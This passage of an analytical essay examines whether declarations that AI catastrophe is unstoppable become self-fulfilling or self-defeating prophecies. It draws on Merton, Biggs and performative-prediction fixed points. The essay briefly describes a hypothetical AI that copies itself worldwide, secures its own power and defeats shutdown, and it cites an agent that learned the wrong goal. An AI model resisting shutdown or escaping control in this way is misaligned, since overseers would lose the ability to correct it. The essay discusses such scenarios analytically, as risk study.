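# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies in declarations that AI catastrophe is unstoppable

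## What it means to say that AI can no longer be controlled

A declaration of lost control is an unconditional public statement that nobody can now prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The catastrophe is usually human extinction, or a future in which people permanently have no say. Such statements interest social theorists as well as AI researchers because the audience includes the people whose conduct decides the outcome. Predicting an eclipse does not affect the moon, but engineers, voters and ministers who hear that AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does may work less hard to prevent it, or harder.

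### Misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control

Developers train modern AI systems on very large amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The report describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

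Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than any person. Nobody is known to have built it. Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns a system that is both misaligned and far more capable than the people who would have to correct it.

Loss of control is a stronger notion than misalignment. The same experts reserve the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats these two cases as different problems. Governments need a plan for recovering control when doing so is extremely costly, but when recovery is impossible, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher adds that even an irrecoverable loss of control would not always end in extinction. Loss of control also does not require an AI system to rebel, since the definition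 in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control to AI systems.

By these definitions, nobody has yet shown that control is gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence predates December 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. The more recent *Singapore Consensus*, from August 2026, finds evidence of particular component capabilities, but not proof that today's systems could cause a full loss of control. So a declaration of lost control made in late 2026 is best read as a claim that the loss can no longer be prevented, rather than a report that it has already happened.

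Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk. President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Anthropic has since delayed some of its own training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), while Congress remains divided, according to Garekar (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

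### Four kinds of statement

People who talk about AI catastrophe in public make at least four different kinds of claim, and listeners often run them together.

One such claim is a probability estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sees "about a 50% chance" that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Irving does not claim that the figure is precise. He uses it to convey that the basic disputes about AI remain open and will probably stay open until it is too late to change course.

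A number like this is an average over what people might do. Write D for the catastrophe and a for a course of action, such as racing ahead, slowing down or stopping. Then

P(D) = Σ P(a) × P(D | a)

or in words: take the chance that humanity follows each course, multiply it by the chance of catastrophe on that course, and add up the results. Very different pictures can yield the same total. Perhaps the odds are even whatever anyone does. Or perhaps (to invent some numbers) catastrophe has a 90% chance if companies race ahead and a 10% chance if they stop, and the two courses are equally likely, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Irving's view is plainly nearer to the second picture. The essay puts the outcome down to what people do over the next two to ten years, and it argues for a pause now.

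Published estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI range from near zero to near 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers any figure a wild guess and the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% when he backed Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned in protest. Some of these people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

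Even a 99.99% probability of catastrophe does not imply that nothing can be done. Whatever Yampolskiy's own reasons for that figure, a person could reach it by believing that a worldwide halt would certainly work but that governments have only one chance in ten thousand of agreeing to it.

A conditional warning states what will happen unless people act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) warns that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In the notation above, it puts P(D | build) close to one. But it describes the situation as "not hopeless", because superintelligence did not yet exist and people could still prevent its creation.

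Readers sometimes miss the "if". The two writers belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) classes MIRI's narrative as "explicitly fatalistic", in a sentence that goes on to say catastrophe comes "unless" there is drastic intervention. "Fatalistic" is a strange word for a conditional claim, but its use suggests how easily an audience can take a warning to mean that catastrophe is inevitable. Anyone studying the effect of such statements has to ask what listeners understood as well as what the speaker said.

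Another claim is that AI development, or a race to develop it, is inevitable. Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This rules out one course of action but leaves open how the others would end, and Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can be very small. *The Stories We Govern By* attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen an optimism that rests on the inevitable working of markets. Others disagree that the future is fixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

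A declaration of lost control goes further than any of these. Yudkowsky made one in a 2022 post that called humanity's survival "unattainable". Formally, the claim is that P(D | a) is close to one for every course of action a still open, so it hardly matters which one people choose.

### The danger claim and the futility claim

A declaration that AI can no longer be controlled combines a danger claim, that the threat is grave, with a futility claim, that no action can avert it. Neither claim follows from the other.

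Many people accept that AI is dangerous but deny that trying to control it is futile. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), a former adviser to President Obama, takes seriously the possibility that AI will end the human species. He writes that companies and the government both say they cannot stop because of a race with China. He calls this powerlessness "an illusion" and lists measures a government could require, including standardized safety tests before release and reports of dangerous incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept the danger and reject futility in their book, so Yudkowsky has publicly taken both sides of the futility question without changing his claim about the danger.

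In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, denies that AI poses an existential threat. He calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to failed predictions of famine and overpopulation. A reader who agrees with Lewis has no reason to call catastrophe unstoppable, because they see nothing to avert. They may also do nothing about AI risk, and an observer who saw only their inaction could mistake it for hopelessness.

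A person can believe the danger is modest and still accept a kind of futility. Amodei recalls people who imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. If that probability were 2%, the danger would be smaller than most of the estimates above, but effort still could not reduce it.

People give two different grounds for the futility claim, though they can sound alike in a speech about the end of the world. Some say that no method of control would work even if everyone adopted it, which is a claim about engineering. Others say that a method might work but companies and governments will never adopt it. Only this second claim is a forecast of human conduct, so companies and governments that hear it could prove it wrong by adopting the method.

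### What depends on human choices

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The last condition is almost by definition a matter of choice, because somebody decides whether an AI system may run code, move money or operate part of a power grid.

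The other two conditions also depend partly on people's choices. Companies decide whether and how quickly to build more capable systems, how carefully to train them, how much to spend on studying their internal workings, and whether to hold them back when something looks wrong. If a system begins to act outside human control, officials may still have to decide, quickly and at great cost, whether to shut down the computers and networks it runs on.

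Other parts of the story do not depend on anyone's opinion. These include whether a given training method, applied at a given scale, produces a system with the intended goals, and whether a system with certain abilities can get round a certain kind of shutdown switch. People can find out more about such facts, and they can choose a different method or a better switch, but feeling confident or despairing about a method does not change whether it works.

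In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. This is a technical claim, and its truth does not depend on how many people believe it. Whether anyone builds superintelligence is a choice, however, and if the book changes what happens, it will do so by influencing that choice.

What people say about uncontrollable AI might affect how AI systems turn out, because developers train them on human writing, including predictions about AI. How a training text affects a system's behaviour is still a technical fact, but people control what they write and which texts they train on.

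*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that how people respond to AI depends on how they interpret it, and that many extinction scenarios leave this cause out. The criticism is fair, but interpretation matters only as long as people's choices can affect the outcome, and there could come a point after which they can't.

Suppose that at some future date an AI system has copied itself to machines on every continent, secured its own power supply and become able to defeat any attempt to switch it off. Regaining control is impossible in Gruetzemacher's sense, and the system is going to wipe out humanity. An engineer who has worked all this out goes on television and says that control is gone and nothing will bring it back. The engineer is right. Some viewers despair and others form a resistance, and it makes no difference to the outcome, because every choice that could have mattered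 lies in the past. The declaration is true and has no influence on the catastrophe. (It may well influence how people spend their remaining weeks.)

In a variant of this case, the system still depends on power grids that humans can shut down, but doing so would kill a horrifying number of people. The engineer doesn't know this and gives the same speech. Ministers who believe it see no reason to cause those deaths, so they leave the grids running. The system uses the time to end its dependence on the grids, and a month later the speech is accurate.

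A viewer could not tell the two broadcasts apart, and neither could a historian who knew only that the engineer said control was lost and that catastrophe followed. Learning whether a declaration had any influence requires comparing what people did after hearing it with what they would have done otherwise.

In the second case the ministers responded to the claim of futility. They could instead have responded to the claim of danger and cut the power within the hour. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, treats the first reaction as a risk of its own forecasts, with people concluding that "if failure is fated, effort is pointless", and recommends conditional phrasing as a precaution. A declaration that AI is beyond control gives people both a reason to try harder and a reason to stop trying, and logic alone does not determine which prevails. Efforts to prevent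 catastrophe may fall because people think they are useless (demobilization), or rise because someone has predicted the catastrophe (countermobilization). They may also stay the same because people disbelieve the speaker or have no power over the matter.

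## Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy and its opposite

When a prediction changes what people do, the change can make the prediction come true or make it fail. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about both possibilities, twelve years apart.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins with "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". He was building on a maxim by the older sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences."

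### A bank, a war and the misery of the workers

Merton's main illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and holds plenty of cash, but like any bank it cannot repay every depositor on the same day. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, and the growing queue alarms others, who join it. The run starts on a Wednesday, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent.

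Nobody has to want the bank to fail, and each depositor has a sensible reason to join the queue once others have. Afterwards, whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error", because events seem to confirm a belief that was false when people first acted on it.

Merton's brief remark about war is closer to what people say about AI. Two governments become convinced that war is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both stockpile weapons and soldiers, and eventually the expectation of war helps to cause one. These governments do more because of their belief, whereas a legislator who thinks nobody can stop AI would mostly do less, and it is harder to show that inaction caused a disaster.

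Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, describes the opposite case. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would collect in fewer and fewer hands while the masses grew more miserable. Socialists spread this message, and workers who heard it saw how weak they were when they bargained with employers one at a time. They organized and bargained together, which slowed the developments Marx had predicted and may have stopped some of them. Brandmayr (2023) points out in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that Merton's essay treats such reactions as an obstacle to successful social planning.

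In 1948 Merton mentioned this kind of prediction only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy". The logician John Venn had used the same adjective in the nineteenth century. Venn imagined an office that sells life insurance in Madeira. Based on past death rates, it charges English customers a high premium and tubercular customers a low one. English people with tuberculosis read the tables and all insure themselves as tubercular. The English group loses its healthiest members and the tubercular group gains its least healthy, so both groups die faster than the tables predicted. Venn thought a slight readjustment of the premiums would solve the problem, which amounts to looking for what later theorists called a fixed point.

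Merton contrasted all such cases with the return of Halley's comet, which astronomers can predict without changing its orbit. The claim that AI can no longer be stopped is partly about whether any method of control would work, which, like the comet's orbit, doesn't depend on what people predict. It is also about whether anyone will adopt such a method, and predictions can influence that, just as they can cause a run on a bank.

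### Biggs's stricter definition

Plenty of false beliefs have consequences, and it would be unhelpful to call all of them self-fulfilling. The sociologist Michael Biggs wanted a narrower term. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, which lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among later names for the same idea, requires a sequence of belief, action and outcome:

1. X believes that Y is p.
2. X therefore does b.
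3. Because X does b, Y becomes p.

For instance, a teacher believes that a pupil is very able and therefore sets harder work and gives more encouragement. The pupil does very well as a result. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the pupil actually improves, not if the teacher only imagines an improvement.

Biggs tests the sequence by asking whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had believed the pupil was mediocre. Experimenters can answer this by picking pupils at random, telling teachers that these pupils have special promise, and comparing them with the rest at the end of the year. Biggs cites a pooled analysis of such experiments in which, under the most favourable conditions, 63% of the pupils described as promising scored above the median of the others on an IQ test. The figure would be 50% if teachers' beliefs had no effect, so the beliefs mattered, but not enormously.

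Biggs finds another requirement implicit in Merton, that at least some of the participants must mistake the direction of cause. The teacher and the pupil think that the pupil's ability produced the teacher's high opinion, when the high opinion produced the performance. The mistake is natural because beliefs usually do reflect the facts. In the usual case, an able pupil does well, the teacher has noticed the ability, and changing the teacher's mind would not change the result. Biggs calls this case an "inductively derived prophecy".

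The requirement also excludes conventions. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and by doing so they make the expectation true. But they understand why this works, and they switch sides in France.

Some people who call AI unstoppable are like drivers who keep left because everyone else does. An executive who says "it is pointless for us to pause unless our rivals do" may know that the rivals are thinking the same thing. If so, explaining Merton's idea would not help, because the executive needs some assurance that the rivals would pause too. A minister who sees that no country has strict AI laws, and concludes that such laws are impossible, may instead be making the mistake Biggs describes. Biggs suggests asking whether the outcome would change if the participants understood what was really causing it, and in the minister's case it might.

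The definition fits human extinction a little awkwardly, because nobody would be left afterwards to draw the wrong conclusion. People would have to make the mistake earlier, while they were giving up, by taking each failure as further proof that they were right to give up.

### Who would have to give up

According to the philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a prediction can fulfil itself only if somebody treats it as credible and acts on it, and the predicted outcome is sensitive to that action. A declaration that AI can no longer be stopped could fail to meet any of these conditions, and which ones it is likely to fail depends on the audience.

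Suppose that legislators believe the declaration and drop a bill requiring safety tests before release. A company then releases an unsafe system, and people lose control of it. The declaration caused this only if more hopeful legislators would have passed the bill, the company would have obeyed it, and the tests would have caught the problem. If the legislators opposed the bill all along, the declaration was not the cause. Biggs raises a similar doubt about Merton's main application, racial discrimination in the United States. White Americans said that black Americans were intellectually inferior and denied them decent schools, but Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear. If so, correcting the belief would not have led white Americans to provide decent schools. A legislator who dislikes regulation may likewise find it convenient to think that regulating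 AI is hopeless.

A declaration that AI catastrophe is unstoppable could fulfill itself if it drives away a safety researcher who would have found a technique for controlling advanced systems, and companies then deploy those systems without it. But researchers may not believe the declaration, because they are better placed than almost anyone to check whether it is true. Biggs notes that solvent banks could survive a panic because they kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. If things really were hopeless, though, the best-informed people might also be the first to leave. Despair about one kind of work can also push people into another. Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and went on to campaign against superintelligence. Even if a researcher does quit, the outcome may be the same, because a colleague may find the technique or companies might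 have ignored it anyway.

The chain for funders looks most like a bank run. A foundation stops paying for safety research because it considers the money wasted, other donors assume that the foundation knows something, and research groups close for lack of money. But donors have less reason to panic than depositors do. Biggs explains that depositors lose little by withdrawing savings from a sound bank but can lose everything by leaving them in a failing one, so it is rational to run even if the rumour is probably false. A donor who wants to prevent extinction risks only a wasted grant by staying, whereas leaving could contribute to extinction if the cause isn't hopeless.

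Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grant would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million if control is still possible, and that the donor sees only a 10% chance that it is. The expected reduction is one in ten million, or 800 lives in a population of eight billion. A donor who reasons this way would give up only if almost certain that control is impossible. Many donors do not reason this way, and some would rather save fewer people for sure. The chain also breaks if a government or a company replaces the lost money.

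Members of the public mostly influence AI through other people, so their chain is the longest. Voters who think nothing can be done stop writing to their representatives, the representatives conclude that nobody cares, and the bill fails. Every doubtful link in the legislators' chain then has to hold as well. One voter's silence makes no difference, so a great many people have to believe the same discouraging claim at once. Merton thought this depended on the speaker. In 1971 Richard Nixon said he was counting on his optimistic economic forecast to become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Brandmayr quotes a late comment by Merton, who was inclined to tell Nixon that public figures' prophecies fulfil themselves only when the prophet has "acquired widespread credibility". Few people who talk about AI have that credibility with the whole electorate, and voters who do trust the speaker might get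 angry instead of giving up.

These groups also watch one another, so discouragement could spread between them much as the queue grew outside Merton's bank. Merton thought that escaping such a circle takes a change in institutions, not just a resolve to think differently, and his example was deposit insurance. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year. In the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insured depositors had no reason to rush to withdraw their money, whatever rumors they heard. Long-term grants might protect AI safety research in a similar way, since a group with ten years of funding can keep working while others become discouraged.

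### Was the belief false, and did it matter?

Merton's definition requires a belief that is "originally false", and critics have objected that there is sometimes no prior fact that would make the belief false. In Biggs's example, police attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back. Before the police charged, the crowd may have been neither peaceful nor violent. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". The police's belief was arbitrary if the opposite belief would also have come true, with the police holding back and the crowd going home.

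With AI, the objection does not apply to the claim that no method of control would work, because that claim is already true or false. Whether governments will adopt a method is less settled, like the mood of the crowd. Biggs's reply deals with this second case, but it requires knowing what would have happened if people had believed something else. Psychologists can study this in schools by randomizing what teachers believe about their pupils, but they cannot rerun 2027 with more optimistic ministers.

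An accurate belief can also be self-fulfilling. Merton made the phrase famous, but Shapiro (2012), in *Antedating of "Self-Fulfilling Prophecy"*, found it in an 1842 medical journal, in a passage about telling patients that they will probably die. A doctor could be right about a patient's odds of survival and still worsen them by telling the patient. Similarly, someone who correctly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% could raise it to 80% by persuading enough people to give up.

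A more damaging objection is that the outcome may be overdetermined, meaning that other causes would have produced it anyway. A rumour does not explain the failure of a bank that was going to fail regardless. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, make this precise with a simple model. A bank has cash C and loans L, and owes D to its depositors. Each dollar of loans eventually pays back θ dollars. If the depositors wait, the bank can repay them as long as C + θL is at least D. If they all run, the bank goes into receivership and its loans lose a fraction ρ of their value. What depositors believe decides the bank's fate only when

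(D − C) / L ≤ θ < (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L)

When θ is below this range, the bank fails even if no depositors run. When θ is above it, depositors have no reason to run, because even a bank in receivership could repay them in full.

Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, owes its depositors $90 million, and would lose a fifth of the loans' value in receivership. The range then runs from about 0.89 to 1.11. If borrowers repay exactly what they borrowed (θ = 1), the bank can repay its depositors in full if they stay calm, but it fails if they panic. If θ is 0.8, the bank fails whatever anyone believes.

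A run can ruin a solvent bank, as in Merton's parable, the most famous example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but this apparently seldom happened. Most banks that failed seem to have been doomed already. Correia and colleagues reviewed the evidence on about 160 years of American bank failures and found that runs often finished off insolvent banks but rarely brought down strong ones. Creditors of failed banks recovered only about 75% of their claims on average, which suggests that most of the banks were already insolvent, unless receivership itself destroyed a great deal of value. Strong banks usually survived a run by borrowing from other banks, raising money from investors or temporarily suspending withdrawals. Biggs, who takes the Chicago panic of 1932 as the setting for Merton's parable, also finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail, in Chicago or elsewhere.

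AI could present the same three possibilities. It may be too difficult to control however hard people try, or so easy to control that people would avert catastrophe even if most of them lost hope. A declaration that catastrophe is unstoppable can fulfil itself only in the third case, where a determined effort would succeed and a half-hearted one would fail. Nobody knows whether humanity is in that position, and the history of banking is a reason not to assume that it is. The analogy is imperfect, because depositors who stay calm do nothing to improve a bank's loans, while people who keep working on AI may discover better ways to control it.

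A belief can also affect when something happens without affecting whether it does. According to research that Correia and colleagues cite, panics in the Great Depression mainly hastened the failure of banks that were already weak. Despair might similarly bring an AI catastrophe forward by ten years, which would matter a great deal to the people who would otherwise have lived through those years.

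Merton's Marx example needs the same scrutiny. Workers had reasons unrelated to Marx for forming unions, and they might have organized just as fast if he had never published anything.

### An accusation that fits both sides

People on opposite sides of the argument about AI accuse each other of making self-fulfilling prophecies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that with so much talk about the end of the world "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", and TechSpot took this to mean that the pessimists could bring about what they fear. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar charge against those who talk as if superintelligence were inevitable. It argues that people repeated early speculations about self-improving machines so often that these "acquired the weight of prophecy" and made one imagined future look self-evident.

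Huang's version has the form of a self-fulfilling prophecy, with a belief, an action and an outcome, but each link is open to doubt. Fear of AI could lead people to spend more on safety. Gizmodo, reporting the same remarks, observed that the industry itself uses society-wide risks as marketing because they make its products seem powerful, so alarm may attract investment as well as repel it. Spending that makes AI safer also often makes it more capable, which the pessimists would count as a step towards the catastrophe.

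Brandmayr describes how two opposing sides used Merton's idea in the same court case. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, then asked for arguments about how quickly to end it. The sociologist Lewis Killian ran a survey for the attorney general of Florida, a segregated state. More than 75% of the police and other peace officers who responded expected riots if schools desegregated, and half thought they could not contain the violence. Killian did not regard these as accurate forecasts, but he cited Merton to warn that officers who expected to fail would try less hard to keep order, and so might make their predictions come true. He cautiously suggested a gradual transition.

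The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which wanted rapid desegregation, asked the polling expert Norman Rosenberg to respond. Rosenberg thought that many of the officers were expressing their dislike of desegregation as a prediction, perhaps hoping to frighten the authorities into delay. If the authorities believed the predictions and held back, desegregation would not happen, and Rosenberg also called this a variant of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton had signed a statement favouring firm and simultaneous desegregation.

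Brandmayr thinks neither side was abusing the theory. It is general enough to apply to many beliefs, people can emphasize some of its parts over others, and American courts encourage each side to claim a respected idea for itself. But Brandmayr finds it hard to imagine anyone using the theory to argue that beliefs do not matter at all. So people who hold that AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone thinks cannot consistently accuse their opponents of causing it by holding the wrong beliefs.

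Rosenberg's suspicion also applies to AI. When Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", he combines a forecast with a preference, and a listener cannot tell how far one depends on the other. He may be right on both counts, but a legislator who gives up on a pause because an AI company's chief executive considers it infeasible is in much the same position as a judge reading the Florida survey.

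The Supreme Court told the states in 1955 to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which many people, including Killian, read as permission to go slowly. Killian later wrote that Florida had stayed peaceful, which he credited to gradualism. Gradualism also meant that nobody found out whether the officers would have behaved as badly as they had predicted.

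## Whether a public prediction of catastrophe can be correct

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can try to adjust it for their reaction. But people will then react to the revised forecast, which calls for another revision, seemingly without end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economists could not forecast the economy because a forecast with enough authority would change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, add that he thought the difficulty affected predictions about society in general, but not about nature. If he was right, nobody can publish a correct probability of AI catastrophe while people's choices still affect it.

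Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion, that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a number that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity, which depends partly on the price suppliers expect. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

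### The reaction function

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the public never hears, from public ones. Either kind can fail because the forecaster has misunderstood the world, but a public prediction can also fail because people respond to hearing it.

Write p for the probability of catastrophe that a forecaster announces, and R(p) for the actual probability once people have reacted to the announcement. R is the reaction function. If R(0.9) = 0.4, announcing a 90% risk leaves a 40% risk, so the announcement is wrong. A correct public prediction is a fixed point, a number p for which

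R(p) = p

If nothing people do affects the outcome, R is the same for every p. For instance, if people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe, R(p) is 1 whatever anyone announces, and the only correct announcement is 1.

When people's reactions do matter, the 1954 papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Its one-dimensional case is that if R is continuous and turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number from 0 to 1, then R(p) = p for at least one p. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the actual risk.

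To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p, which is how far the announcement understates the risk. Since R(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. Since g is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there R(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the same argument with a drawing. The bottom of a square shows the announced probability, the side shows the actual probability, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays inside the square and on the paper.

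The bounds on R matter as well as its continuity. If the price of wheat were always a dollar higher than forecasters announced, every announcement would be wrong. The probability of a catastrophe cannot always be higher than the announced one, because it cannot exceed 1.

The theorem guarantees that at least one correct forecast exists, but it doesn't show how many there are, how to find them, or whether anyone would like them.

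### Four ways the public might react

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured R for an AI catastrophe, and whether alarm or despair has the greater effect is an empirical question.

Suppose that alarm helps, and

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces that there is no risk, people do little and the risk is 80%. Each extra ten points of announced risk prompts enough effort to reduce the actual risk by five points. Declaring catastrophe certain therefore lowers the risk to 30%, an example of what Merton called a suicidal prophecy. The correct forecast p satisfies p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8/1.5, or about 53%.

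A forecaster could also reach the correct figure by trial and error. After announcing 100% and seeing the risk change to 30%, they would announce 30%, and so on. The successive figures are 100%, 30%, 65%, 47.5%, 56% and 52%. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the endless revisions that worried Morgenstern converge on the correct figure.

Now suppose that despair harms. The risk is 20% if everyone who works on AI safety carries on and 95% if they all give up. Nobody gives up while the announced risk is 40% or less, everyone has given up by the time it reaches 80%, and in between the actual risk rises in a straight line:

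R(p) = 0.2 when p is at most 0.4

R(p) = 0.2 + 1.875(p − 0.4) when p is between 0.4 and 0.8

R(p) = 0.95 when p is at least 0.8

Three forecasts are correct. If the forecaster announces 20%, everyone keeps working and the risk is 20%. If the forecaster announces 95%, everyone stops and the risk is 95%. The third is about 63%, where some people have stopped and others haven't, but it is unstable. A forecaster who announces 65% and keeps updating honestly will move up to 67%, 70%, 77%, 89% and finally 95%. One who starts at 60% will move down to 57.5%, 53%, 44%, 28% and finally 20%.

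An announcement of 95% would be accurate in this example, but calling catastrophe unstoppable would still be wrong, because the risk is only 20% if people keep working.

A third possibility is that moderate alarm helps and extreme alarm causes despair. Let the actual risk fall in a straight line from 60% when the forecaster announces 0% to 20% when the forecaster announces 60%, then rise to 90% when the forecaster announces 100%. In symbols,

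R(p) = 0.6 − (2/3)p when p is at most 0.6

R(p) = 0.2 + 1.75(p − 0.6) when p is above 0.6

The only fixed point is 36%. On the rising part of the line, the actual risk always stays below the announced one.

If someone declares that catastrophe is certain, the risk jumps to 90%. If an honest forecaster then announces 90%, slightly fewer people despair and the risk drops to 73%. Announcing 73% lowers it to 42%, and after a few small swings the forecasts settle at 36%. Repeated honest forecasts therefore undo the damage from the declaration, provided that the people who gave up come back when the outlook improves.

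Announcing a lower forecast may not bring the risk back down. Suppose that while the risk stood at 90%, researchers left the field and a company released a system that nobody can now withdraw. The risk would then no longer respond to forecasts as it once did. If it stays at 90% whatever anyone announces, 90% is the only correct forecast, even though an announcement of 36% would have been correct a year earlier.

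In the last example, no forecast is correct. A government will order a halt to AI development if the published risk is at least 50%, and not otherwise. The risk is 10% with a halt and 70% without one, so any forecast of 50% or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low. R jumps from 0.7 to 0.1 at p = 0.5 and never equals p. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a continuous function.

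*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes randomizing the forecast as a partial solution in such cases. Suppose the forecaster announces exactly 50% a third of the time, which leads to a 10% risk, and slightly under 50% the rest of the time, which leads to a 70% risk. The actual risk then averages (1/3 × 0.1) + (2/3 × 0.7) = 0.5, which matches the announcements. This would be useful to someone who makes thousands of forecasts, but it is less useful for extinction, which can happen only once, because each individual announcement is still badly wrong.

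In these four examples, announcing a 100% risk leaves actual risks of 30%, 95%, 90% and 10%, so the announcement is wrong each time. It would be correct only if R(1) = 1. This could be because nothing anyone does affects the risk, or because the announcement itself stops people from preventing the catastrophe.

### When several forecasts would be right

In the second example, accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to announce 20% rather than 95%, since either would be true once announced. The forecaster has to choose on other grounds, and an obvious one is that people are much more likely to survive if the announced figure is 20%. So publishing a forecast can be a practical decision as well as a factual one, even for someone who would never knowingly publish a false number.

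The rumour about Merton's bank was false when it began, but a newspaper that predicts a bank run could be right from the start. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works through such a case, in which readers use the newspaper's forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. As in the despair example, the middle one is unstable and the others are stable.

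How people respond to each other largely determines whether more than one forecast could be correct. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) divides people who cooperate conditionally into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think it will be crowded, and they help when they think a common good is in danger. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and help only if they expect others to.

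A forecast of AI catastrophe is partly a forecast that other people will do too little. If they believe the forecast, hermits will work harder and trackers will give up. A volunteer who joins a campaign because it seems about to collapse is a hermit, and a foundation that would pay for safety research only if other foundations did is a tracker. In Palacio-Vera's model, a large enough share of hermits usually brings the group back to a single outcome, even when forecasters don't know how widely the public believes them. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a range of outcomes is possible, and a prediction comes true if everyone believes it.

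### Objections to the theorem

In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* titled *In short*, Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter picks one candidate or another, and a government either orders a halt or doesn't. If R describes choices like these, it may jump between values, but the theorem requires a continuous function.

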